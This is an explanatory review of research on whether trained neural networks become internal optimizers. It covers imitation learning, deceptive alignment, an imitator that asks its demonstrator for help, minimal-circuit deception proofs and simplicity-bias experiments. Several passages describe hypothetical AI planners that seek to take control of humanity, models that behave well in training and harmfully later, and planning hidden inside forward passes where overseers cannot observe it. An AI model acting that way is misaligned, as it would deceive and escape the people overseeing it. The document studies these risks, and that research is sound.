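V4.1-Flash's main network is 94 per cent larger than V4-Flash's, but it uses only 23 per cent more parameters for each token it writes. V4.1-Flash also has another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module, which it accesses sparsely. Across the three models, factual recall rises with the size of the main network, but coding performance does not. This is consistent with extra experts mainly helping a model remember things, but the evidence is weak because the models also differ in their training data and the memory module may account for some of V4.1-Flash's recall.

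Extra experts add no layers to a network, so they give it no more steps in which to compare plans. They are closer to extra rows in a table, although they do compute and the network can combine them in many ways. A company can therefore double a model's parameter count by adding experts without giving it much more capacity for the search an internal optimizer performs.

### Whether anyone pays for simplicity

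Customers want a model that works on their own tasks, most of which were not in its training. A model could do this by learning a short general rule, or companies could train it on so many tasks that few are unfamiliar. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes companies taking the second approach, building in skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, and points out that people don't need to practise with every program they might use. This kind of training could produce many heuristics.

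Some evidence suggests that a variety of training environments helps agents with unseen tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models how to divide a budget between environments, tasks and attempts, and ranks environments first. Its recommended division beat a naive one by 8.3 percentage points on held-out tasks. But its environments cost at most about $12 each, and the ranking would change at about $40 each. A $20,000 copy of a website is far above that price, even if it can support hundreds of tasks.

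Weight decay, a common choice in training, might favour simplicity as a side effect. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so parameters stay large only if they keep reducing the error. DeepSeek set it to 0.1 for V4.1-Flash. In the usual form of the method, that setting would shrink a parameter that nothing else affected to below a thousandth of its starting value over the first 28 trillion tokens. This plausibly removes parts of a network that it doesn't use. But a network with small parameters doesn't necessarily have a short description, since 0.001237 can take as many bits to write down as 1.237.

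Weight sharing is more directly connected to description length. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so it needs only one copy of a rule for closing brackets. Sparse experts partly undo this because they send different tokens through different parameters. Varied training data could also favour general rules, though a large model has room to memorise much of it.

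These effects are plausible, but a training recipe alone doesn't show that they occur. Developers choose weight decay because it improves results or keeps training stable, and neither benefit shows that the network has learned a shorter algorithm. Researchers would have to measure simplicity bias directly to show that. There is commercial evidence of a demand for generalisation, but the inference from that demand to simplicity is still theoretical.

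### The price of thinking

The cost of running a model works against search, because every extra token of reasoning costs money. DeepSeek built this cost into the reward for V4.1-Flash. During reinforcement learning, it deducted

min(C, k(b) × ℓ/L)

from the reward for each answer. Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest possible deduction. The rate k(b) depends on b, an effort level between 1 and 100 that the model receives with its instructions. Each fixed increase in b cuts the rate by the same factor, so at high effort the model loses little by thinking for longer. Customers can choose effort levels of 50, 75 or 100.

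This is a time penalty, but customers can relax it by paying for more tokens. Cursor made a similar compromise when it trained Composer 1.5 to think very little about easy problems and to keep thinking about hard ones until it found a satisfying answer. If the model's reasoning on hard problems includes search, it would resemble the network described earlier that runs heuristics on most inputs and searches on a few.

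Some customers pay to save time instead. Cursor offers a faster, equally intelligent version of Composer 2.5 at six times the price per token, and makes it the default.

The penalty on computation may also weaken. Epoch AI argues that although reasoning costs recur with every use, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. It also agrees with an earlier analysis that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so is often more efficient than more reinforcement learning. This is the 2019 toy model's choice between optimizing in training and optimizing in use, and here the economics often favour use.

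DeepSeek's penalty applies only to written reasoning. A forward pass takes about the same amount of compute whether the network uses it to compare plans or to apply a heuristic. Pressure for shorter answers could therefore lead a model to rely more on heuristics, or to do more of its planning inside each pass, where it is harder to observe.

### Narrow services or general agents

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could avoid internal optimizers by building many specialised services, but commercial pressure might prevent this. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers will prefer agents to tools, which only give advice for people to act on. If a person takes up half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast tool can only double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, a company gains more by removing the person.

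Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiments to run. It can also decline to act, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. He accepts that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, which is consistent with companies starting from imitation, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

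One could reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, and that reinforcement learning only directs it. Agents would then have less of an advantage than Branwen expects. Composer 1.5 is a partial counterexample, since its later training took more computing power than its pre-training. But computing power doesn't measure how much a model learned at each stage.

Even if Branwen is right about the market, being an agent is different from being an internal optimizer. Google Maps is a standard example of a tool, yet it searches through possible routes and scores them. Programmers wrote that search, but a neural network could learn to search and still only give advice. An agent could also act on heuristics instead of searching.

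A narrow product can also be built from a general model. Composer 2.5 specialises in coding, but Cursor built it from Moonshot's general model Kimi K2.5 and trained it for long tasks. DeepSeek instead used specialist models as a step towards a general agent, picking the best teacher for each domain and distilling them all into V4.1-Flash.

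## Imitating human decisions: would a good imitator have to plan?

Commercial language models are first trained to imitate people, and people often plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that imitating people who plan makes a model more likely to become an internal optimizer, a suggestion that can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the model has to reason about planners. A good way to predict what someone will do is to work out what they want and which action would achieve it, and a system that can do this for another person can probably use the same method to choose its own actions. On the other reading, the model itself comes to reason like a human, because predicting people might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another".

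Suppose a network predicts the moves of Anna, a chess player who likes to attack. If the network reasons about Anna, it contains a description of her and searches for the move she would prefer. If it reasons like Anna, her liking for attack is part of how it evaluates every position. The predictions would be the same in both cases, but an experimenter could try to tell them apart by changing the network's description of the player. A network that reasons about Anna would then search for the move the new player would prefer, while a network that reasons like her has no separate description to change.

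A language model imitates millions of writers with different aims, so a search whose target can change would probably be more useful to it than one fixed set of motives. Hubinger and colleagues add that modelling people could help even with tasks that don't explicitly involve them, if people produced the training data.

None of this shows that a good imitator has to plan. People do many things out of habit, and written records usually contain the results of their planning but not the planning itself. A network with enough heuristics might reproduce those results without comparing alternatives. This is why researchers have also trained chess networks to imitate a search program, whose planning they understand much better than a person's.

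### Krueger's argument

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short forum post from 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that a flexible model with a bias towards simplicity should learn to plan if it is trained to imitate human decisions. Planning is part of the process that produces those decisions, and the model should learn a good approximation of that process. But the approximation will probably not be exact, so the model might become a planner whose aims differ from a person's. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals, which are goals like acquiring resources that help with almost any other goal, and this could make it dangerous.

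In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and the AI learns to plan without the limit. A shopkeeper might think only about next year's profits. An AI that copied her goal without her time limit would care about profits in every future year and have much more reason to protect itself from interference.

Krueger later added a note describing his post as basically an argument that imitating human decisions, or the outputs of any other planning process, is especially likely to produce mesa-optimization. In online discussions, he said a simplicity bias would favour something like a planner over something like a table of memorised answers. He also thought superhuman planning was presumably simpler to describe than human planning, so he was less worried about a roughly human planner with a slightly wrong goal.

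Suppose that the time limit takes 10 extra bits to describe, and that a simplicity bias halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit. The unlimited planner then starts out 1,024 times as probable as the limited one. Suppose also that the limited planner assigns twice as much probability as the unlimited planner to each choice in which the person ignores a distant benefit. Ten such choices make the two planners equally probable, and twenty make the limited planner 1,024 times as probable. Human records contain far more than twenty examples of short-sightedness, so the unlimited planner would remain the more probable of the two only if such choices hardly ever appeared in the training data.

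Another participant made the similar objection that recorded human behaviour doesn't include taking over the world, so a learner that updates by Bayes' rule would immediately discard every hypothesis on which the person is a planner capable of it. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because he had in mind something closer to a neural network than to an ideal Bayesian learner. A network might suddenly learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. That danger seems manageable if developers finish training before they let the system act, although they would need a way to check that it had learned the limits.

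The participant also said that the point of imitating people is to produce a weak, cautious and rather lazy mesa-optimizer, since that is what people are. On this view, imitation that didn't produce an internal optimizer would have gone badly wrong. The two therefore agreed that imitation produces internal optimizers but disagreed about whether these would be dangerous.

Krueger's post also lists three doubts about his own argument. First, the person being imitated may know things the imitator can't see. If a doctor's decisions depend on how a patient looks and the imitator has only written notes, it may learn something very different from the doctor's reasoning. Second, mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless. Third, developers could restrict the range of models to exclude planners. This restriction would presumably make the model worse at imitating people whenever they plan,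 so it could be expensive for a company. He ends by saying he is significantly uncertain how much the problem matters.

### Optimizing in order to imitate

Krueger's imitator optimizes because the person it copies does. An imitator could also contain an optimizer whose objective is to imitate well. AI researchers drew this distinction in 2022 in an online discussion of disagreements between the AI safety writers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

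Suppose a text reads "the prime factors of 8,051 are". A network that optimizes in order to imitate would solve the problem, because it needs the answer, 83 and 97, to predict the next words. A network that optimizes only because people do might fail here, but succeed if the text showed someone working through the problem. It could then continue as a person would, by rewriting 8,051 as 90² − 7², which factors into 83 × 97.

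One participant argued that training on human thoughts would, in the limit, produce a powerful optimizer that works out how to imitate them. Another replied that the question was whether a misaligned optimizer would appear before AI surpassed people. It was much easier to get the language models of the time to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by giving them text they could predict only by finding the solution. Each more capable model that still worked this way would be weak evidence that such an optimizer would appear late. This inference was reasonable in 2022, but it is harder to apply to later models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

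Others found the distinction confusing, since a system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. This is correct under the 2019 definition, but the two kinds of optimizer have different internal objectives. If an experimenter changed the goal of the person in the text, a search that comes from imitating that person should pursue the new goal, while a search that serves prediction would still optimize for accuracy and use the new goal only as information.

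The discussion also included an argument that larger imitators will come to contain optimizers that aim at prediction. It assumes a bounded simplicity prior, which favours short descriptions but excludes or penalizes hypotheses that need too much computation. The networks of 2022 were too small to represent a human brain, so they couldn't imitate one exactly. A large enough network could, but a direct description of a brain is so long that the prior would give it a tiny probability.

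A cleverer learner could do better by using evidence about the rest of the world. Brains are complicated but not random, and someone who knew that they evolved under pressure to save energy could infer some of their features. Simulating the whole world, brains included, would take too much computation. But a short program that reasoned about the evidence and searched for the best prediction might be feasible, and the prior would favour it over a direct description of a brain.

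The weakest step in the argument is from a program that is good at inference to one that is an agent. The participant who made the argument defended this step with infra-Bayesianism, which they take to imply that sophisticated reasoning about what is true can't be fully separated from reasoning about what to do. People who don't accept the theory have been given little other reason to accept the step.

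Another participant thought computation mattered more than description length. Many simple procedures can optimize if they run long enough, but a network has far less computation for each prediction than was used to train it. Someone else replied that training doesn't particularly reward speed among algorithms that fit inside the network, whereas pressures such as weight decay act more like a penalty on complexity. The participant who proposed the argument could not name a concrete task that would mark the change.

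### Whether the optimizer would be dangerous

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter mostly dispute that an optimizer inside an imitator would be dangerous, and only occasionally that there would be one. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

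One reader objected that nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so we have no data on what people would do if they had it, and some might well take it. The reader still thought imitation was likely to be safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to give an AI such power.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about how to achieve a goal must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subroutine for such reasoning needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. The subroutine might work out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured, but no computers would be built unless something carried out the plan. An imitator uses the plan only to help predict what a person would do.

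This is less reassuring for an AI agent, because its outputs may be real emails. An agent that accurately imitates someone carrying out a plan does carry out the plan. Its safety then depends on the plan being one a person would have made.

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as a claim about optimal action. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might model some human actions as optimal and then act optimally itself, which would typically involve taking control of humanity. They object that no human action has ever been optimal in this sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is not taking over the world to make sure it turns out well.

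They also point out that an imitator has to explain all of its training data. An explanation in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few would be cumbersome. And if a small change would make an explanation fit the data better, an advanced learner will probably make that change.

Their restatement is more extreme than Krueger's own example, because a planner without a time limit need not be optimal. The point about explaining all the data also applies to his example, but how strong it is depends on how the network plans. A single planner can learn the time limit from short-sighted choices in any situation and apply it in every other. But separate planners for, say, shopping and scientific research may each have to learn the limit from their own examples, and one with few examples might not learn it.

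Cohen and Hutter do dispute that the optimizer would exist in the case of deceptive alignment, in which an optimizer with some other objective performs well in training so that training won't change it. Such an imitator would need one part that predicts people and another that decides whether to use the prediction. During training, the second part would always have to decide to use it. A fixed rule could do this more simply, so Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the optimizer with such a rule. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the network's architecture and the two parts might share parameters.

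### Model N and Model M

Cohen and Hutter's most detailed argument concerns an optimizer that aims at accurate prediction. As they reconstruct it, Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor may have to decide what to think about, and would do so in order to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the part of the system that makes these decisions would try to gain that control.

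To compare its options, this subroutine needs a model of the effects of each one. Model N covers only the computation that produces the prediction. It gives the prediction's expected accuracy for each choice about what to attend to. In Model M, the same choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which could affect things outside the computer.

Both models fit the subroutine's past experience, because engineers build computers so that the intermediate steps of a calculation don't disturb the outside world. Model N is simpler, so Cohen and Hutter expect the subroutine to use it. Some unusual computation might affect the outside world through a hardware flaw, but a subroutine that used Model N would have no reason to look for one and would be very unlikely to find one by accident.

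Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity, even though the subroutine already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including the computer, to predict people. That picture includes only what the subroutine actually does, while planning requires comparing this with actions it will never take. Model M therefore needs an extra rule for how to alter the computer's state for each action under consideration. If that rule took 30 bits to describe, Model M would start with about a billionth of Model N's probability. The two models agree about all past experience, so more experience of the same kind would never raise that fraction.

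The argument is fairly convincing for a network that only predicts fixed text. Even if the network used Model M, most effects on the outside world would come too late to improve the current prediction. Text that describes how language models work might make the extra rule shorter, but those effects would still come too late.

The argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where an agent sends a command, reads the result and may receive its reward many steps later. Its experience then includes effects on the outside world that influence its reward and that Model N can't explain. Most of the commercial agents described earlier go through reinforcement learning after imitation, so the argument applies only to the first part of their training. Cohen and Hutter don't claim that it applies to the rest. They think long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible are a serious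 danger, and they want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

### An imitator that asks for help

We may also be able to limit the harm an imitator can do without knowing how it works internally. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) design an imitator that can ask the person it imitates, called the demonstrator, what to do. Their guarantee holds even if the setting never restarts and one mistake can change everything that follows, whereas earlier guarantees applied to settings that restart after each attempt.

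The imitator considers many models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help. For example, if one plausible model gives "left" 70 per cent and "right" 30 per cent, and another gives each 50 per cent, the imitator goes left with a probability of 50 per cent, goes right with 30 per cent and asks for help with 20 per cent. If any plausible model assigns a dangerous action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking.

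As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the paper, explains the connection with internal optimizers. One of the plausible models might be an optimizer that predicts the demonstrator accurately for a long time and then recommends something harmful. At that point it would disagree with the correct model, and the imitator would ask for help. Asking for help limits what such an optimizer could accomplish, but it doesn't stop one from arising or remove planning that the imitator has correctly learned from the demonstrator.

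The imitator asks less often as it learns. As restated in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), the result is that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total over infinite time. The probability must therefore approach zero, though it could do so slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition but would lead to about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

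*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also applies the method to reinforcement learning. Developers commonly penalize a model during reinforcement learning for behaving too differently from an imitator. The paper shows that if the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one, this penalty doesn't reliably prevent behaviour that the demonstrator would avoid. An imitator that asks for help solves this problem in theory, but it requires too much computation to run exactly, so developers would have to approximate it. The proof doesn't cover approximations.

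The guarantee also assumes that the correct model of the demonstrator has some initial probability. Cohen and colleagues say that the imitator can be larger than the demonstrator, but if the demonstrator is human, the imitator's hypotheses must include an exact statistical model of a person. The demonstrator also has to be available, and waiting for an answer has to be safe. A commenter on the forum post worried that many AI systems might all stop to ask at once.

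The same discussion also covered how many questions the imitator would need to ask. If the wrong models took turns recommending something harmful, the imitator might have to ask about one question for each wrong model. The number of questions would then be inversely proportional to the correct model's initial probability, which one commenter put below 1 in 2 to the power of 10<sup>14</sup> for a model of a human being. One of the post's authors replied that this case was unrealistic, because ordinary observations would quickly rule out most of the wrong models. The number of questions would then depend mainly on how probable the treacherous models were compared with the correct one.

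Another commenter worked this out for a simple case with two actions and models that make definite predictions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total initial probability of the harmful models, and δ a lower limit on that of the correct one. The imitator then needs roughly

log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) + ε/δ

questions. Early on, it asks only when the models are almost evenly split, so each answer rules out about half of the remaining probability. Later, an answer may rule out only one model. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, about 1,010 questions are enough. But one participant thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2<sup>100</sup> or more, in which case the imitator would need over 10<sup>30</sup>.

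## Whether training favours short programs, and whether short programs search

Many arguments about imitation assume an ideal learner that gives shorter hypotheses a higher initial probability. They apply to real networks only if gradient descent also favours short programs. Even then, that preference leads to internal optimizers only if the short programs that do well are search procedures.

### The compression argument

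Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to select less complex algorithms, so when a task needs a complicated policy, training favours a compressed version of it. A search procedure is one such version. A chess program with a tree search stores a method of finding the right move instead of storing the right move for every position. It also needs less information in advance, because it can work out which features of a position matter when it reaches that position. Search shortens a program most when the details of a task vary but the same strategy works throughout, as in chess. It probably wouldn't shorten a classifier trained on random noise, which has no general pattern to exploit.

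Their illustration is a network that has to output a path through one long maze. If the path has 1,000 turns with three choices at each, storing it takes about 1,585 bits, because each choice takes log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.585 bits. If a general path-finding program takes an assumed 500 bits, and each extra bit halves a program's initial probability, the path-finder starts out about 2<sup>1,085</sup> times as probable as the stored path. At 500 bits, the path-finder is shorter than any stored path of 316 turns or more.

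A training process that selected strongly for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that could solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one. The compression argument differs here from the argument about varied tasks, which gives no reason to expect search to emerge from training on a single situation.

The example assumes that the network receives the maze as input. Otherwise the path-finder would need to store a map, including the dead ends, which would probably take more bits than storing the path. The comparison also leaves out time. A path-finder that spreads out from the entrance one junction at a time needs at least 1,000 sequential steps to reach the exit. A network with 50 layers can't run that many steps in one forward pass, but it could easily look up a stored turn.

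### A fixed amount of computation

Vendrov's objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* is mainly about running time. The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. It doesn't account for how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until the items are in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average to sort 20 different items.

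Vendrov thinks the compression argument appeals to people because programmers look for short programs, since their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a calculation whose size is already fixed, to find the best approximate answer that fits within it. Vendrov's illustrative budget is 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would use computation that the network could have used for better heuristics, and he doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions enough to make up for this.

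There are faster ways to solve the maze, but they exceed other limits, such as memory. A network could join short routes into longer ones, doubling their length each time, and cover 1,000 turns in ten rounds. But it would have to record which junctions connect to which. A maze with 3,000 junctions has 9 million ordered pairs, and storing one bit for each would take over a megabyte, more than ten times the memory in Vendrov's example.

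Vendrov accepts that training might still select search in environments with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Heuristics have no shortcuts to exploit there, so search is at most slightly less efficient, and a bias towards simplicity could lead training to select it. His objection also doesn't apply to control, so a network could still steer towards a goal as a thermostat does.

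He doesn't regard human evolution as a good guide either. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. They agree that it favours compression and that ordinary deep learning has no such funnel, because gradient descent sets every parameter directly.

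A commenter thought Vendrov was making too much of the genome, since search seems central to what humans can do. Vendrov answered that people owe their success more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at search. He suggested the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar as an example of great skill that probably doesn't come from comparing many possible actions. The commenter replied that both culture and search are important, because humans using heuristics alone could hardly have built printing presses or steam engines without a long process of trial and error.

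Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov used it to mean selection in Demski's sense, which requires comparing candidates. Another participant used it for any general method that takes objectives from a broad class and returns plans that score well on them. On that definition, listing and checking every option is one inefficient kind of search, and good methods mostly work on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov replied that this definition would include methods that calculate the best answer without considering alternatives.

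The broader definition weakens the objection from computation, because a general method can be efficient, but it is also looser than the 2019 definition. One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search much more efficiently. This seems the most likely outcome if search arises within a fixed budget. The network would resemble the chess player who uses intuition to narrow the possible continuations to a few and compares only those.

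### Time penalties and minimal circuits

A time penalty would reward a 50-layer network for finishing its work in ten layers, whereas a fixed budget does not. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty to make internal optimizers less likely. A search does its work while the network is in use, so penalizing computation at that point favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training.

They take this idea to its limit by conjecturing that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. For a single fixed maze, for example, gates that compare routes would be wasted, because a circuit that already contained the right route would need fewer gates.

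If the conjecture were true, a strong penalty on computation might help avoid dangerous optimizers. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger considers the closely related hope that the fastest solution to a task would be honest. The reasoning is that a deceptive model behaves well in training and badly later, so it has to spend time checking whether training is over, which an honest model doesn't need to do.

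Hubinger argues that this can fail when the tasks themselves involve learning. For example, each task might be to classify an image given some labelled examples. The fastest way to handle all such tasks may be to train a model on the examples and then run it, as people do. The minimal circuit would then contain a learning algorithm. That algorithm would be as fast as possible, but the models it finds wouldn't have to be, because nothing penalizes their running time. If the algorithm finds a deceptive model for one of the tasks, the circuit will run that model.

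Hubinger turns this into a result about a single task by combining the set into one task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks. The circuit has to meet the same standard of average performance as before, so the minimal circuit is the same. If the assumptions about the original set are true, the minimal circuit for this single task is therefore deceptive.

A commenter noticed that the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the claim that the circuit searches, so it would work equally well for any other property that a minimal circuit might show on one task in a set. The proof assumes that fast circuits learn, and this assumption is the important one for internal optimizers. A circuit that looks for a good model before running it is already an optimizer, so accepting the assumption means rejecting the 2019 conjecture, even without the proof.

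Another commenter asked why the fastest circuit would learn a policy when it could simply contain one. Learning is necessary when we don't know how to write down a solution, but the minimal circuit is by definition the best one possible, whether or not anybody could find it. Hubinger answered that storing solutions takes more gates as the number of tasks grows. If each solution takes 1,000 gates and a learning algorithm takes a million, learning needs fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. For example, he would be surprised if anything could find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function much faster than a method like gradient descent.

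The commenter agreed that a table of answers would not work for an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected very good heuristics to be faster than learning. Nobody settled the question, but the argument shows that we can't count on a time penalty to prevent search when the tasks are varied enough. The toy model also favours search when tasks are varied.

### Experiments on Boolean functions

A commenter replied to Vendrov that training could favour simple behaviours even without penalizing length. The commenter argued that behaviours with short descriptions take up more of the space of possible parameter settings, so gradient descent, which starts from a random point in that space, would tend to find them.

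Vendrov pointed out that this isn't true of every model. If a model only multiplies its input by a matrix, nearly every matrix produces a different behaviour, which in general has no description shorter than the matrix itself. The reply therefore works only if many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They do when a network has to answer yes or no, because small changes to its parameters usually don't change any of its answers.

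Researchers have measured how often random parameters produce each behaviour in small networks of this kind. A Boolean function takes several yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 128 possible combinations, so 128 bits are enough to list a function's answers in full. There are 2<sup>128</sup> such functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that the probability of getting a particular function f from random parameters obeys an approximate upper limit,

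P(f) ≲ 2<sup>−aK(f)+b</sup>

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The estimate comes from Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens the list of 128 answers by finding repeated patterns in it. If a is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, some simple functions may still be rare.

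This work could not show that the bias was the reason networks generalise well, because researchers had no good way of changing its strength. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units, in which each unit applies the tanh function to its total input. Drawing the initial parameters of such a network from a wider range makes its behaviour more chaotic and weakens its bias towards simple functions. They increased the spread of the initial parameters from 1 to 8 and sampled 100 million sets of parameters to measure the bias.

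They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. Networks with the strong bias made far fewer test errors than networks with the weak one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. For the three target functions they examined most closely, they trained 1,000 networks of each kind. The most common result with the strong bias was a function simpler than the target, while networks with the weak bias usually found functions more complex than the target.

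Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average function. It was still too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2<sup>−0.8K</sup>, where K is complexity in bits, functions with 50 more bits are 2<sup>50</sup> times as numerous, but each is 2<sup>40</sup> times less probable. Together they are about a thousand times as probable as the simpler ones.

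Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent produces roughly the same mix of functions as drawing parameters at random and keeping the networks that fit the data. This supports the commenter's reply to Vendrov, at least for functions of this kind. The bias seems to come mostly from the architecture, and gradient descent doesn't have to select for simplicity.

The strength of the bias depends on the network's details. Another common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In networks that use it, widening the range of initial parameters barely affects the bias. In tests on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, tanh networks with more layers generalised worse, which is consistent with depth weakening their bias. The width of the layers seems to matter little, because calculations for infinitely wide networks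 closely matched the results for small ones.

One referee in the *Peer Review File* called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simplified models, and that making the network bigger changes nothing fundamental. Their answer is reasonable if the question is why networks generalise at all. They acknowledge that the success of models such as GPT-4 probably also depends on other biases that the optimizer introduces.

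The more recent *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies transformers alongside simpler networks, using artificial data with a small number of designed features. A parity feature, for example, depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen inputs are negative, so a network has to consider all of those inputs together. The experimenters control how well each feature predicts the right answer and how easily a network can learn it, so they can offer a network an easy but unreliable feature alongside a difficult but reliable one and see which it uses. This tests what a network favours more directly than measuring the average complexity of the functions it learns, but it still tests functions, not the algorithms that compute them.

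### From simple functions to search

A preference for simple functions need not be a preference for short programs. The networks of Mingard and colleagues have over 10,000 parameters each, yet 128 bits are enough to list a network's outputs for every combination of its seven binary inputs. We can infer little from the simplicity of a network's function about how long or complicated its internal calculation is. A function this small also doesn't require search, since a network can easily store all the answers.

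Lempel–Ziv complexity has a further drawback for the compression argument, which is about policies that look complicated but that a short program can generate. Lempel–Ziv compression works by finding repeated patterns, so it can't detect the underlying simplicity of most of these policies. Vendrov's example of how unpredictable a simple program can be is the 3n+1 rule, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Similarly, a list of the correct first turns in thousands of random mazes might look almost like noise, even though a short path-finding program could produce it. That list would count as complex by the measure used in the experiments, so the bias observed there might make a network less likely to learn it.

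Mingard and colleagues say that other measures of complexity give similar results. This strengthens their conclusion about generalisation but doesn't close this gap, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and any practical substitute will miss some patterns that only a long calculation would reveal.

Even if training does favour short programs, it might not produce search. A maze with no loops can be solved by blocking every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the entrance and exit, and repeating this until only the correct path is left. This program is very short and works on every maze of this kind, but it never proposes, compares or scores routes. It may well be shorter than a program that does. To show that a preference for simplicity leads to internal optimizers, we would have to show that search is the shortest good solution to the task, not merely that it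 is shorter than a list of answers.

### Whether larger networks are simpler

The compression argument seems weaker for larger networks, which have less need to save space. But Hubinger argues in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) that larger networks may learn simpler solutions. He bases this on double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the network grows.

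The rise happens around the size at which the network can only just fit all its training data. Suppose we want to fit a curve to ten slightly inaccurate measurements. A curve with three adjustable numbers will miss most of the points but may follow the general trend. One with ten may have only one way to pass through every point, with wild swings between them. One with a thousand can pass through them in countless ways, so training can settle on a smooth one.

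Hubinger reasons that if networks already fit their training data perfectly and a larger one does better on new data, it must be because more solutions are available to it and training's bias selects a better one. If that bias is approximately towards simplicity, the larger network must have learned a simpler solution. It has more parameters, but he suspects that they contain a lot of noise and that the network would turn out simpler if we could count only its "essential complexity".

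His earlier post, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, treats double descent as strong evidence that implicit biases towards both simplicity and speed are critical to modern machine learning. It says these biases encourage mesa-optimization because optimizers are simple, compressed policies. But by the 2019 paper's reasoning, the bias towards simplicity should encourage mesa-optimization and the bias towards speed should discourage it.

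A commenter called samsamoa noted that double descent appears only if training continues for much longer than necessary. Developers often stop training when performance on separate test data stops improving, and test error then falls as models get bigger, without rising at intermediate sizes. Hubinger replied that the effect still helps explain why bigger models are better. Samsamoa didn't dispute this, but thought that the ability to fit data and the bias both improve steadily with size, with no sudden change from one to the other.

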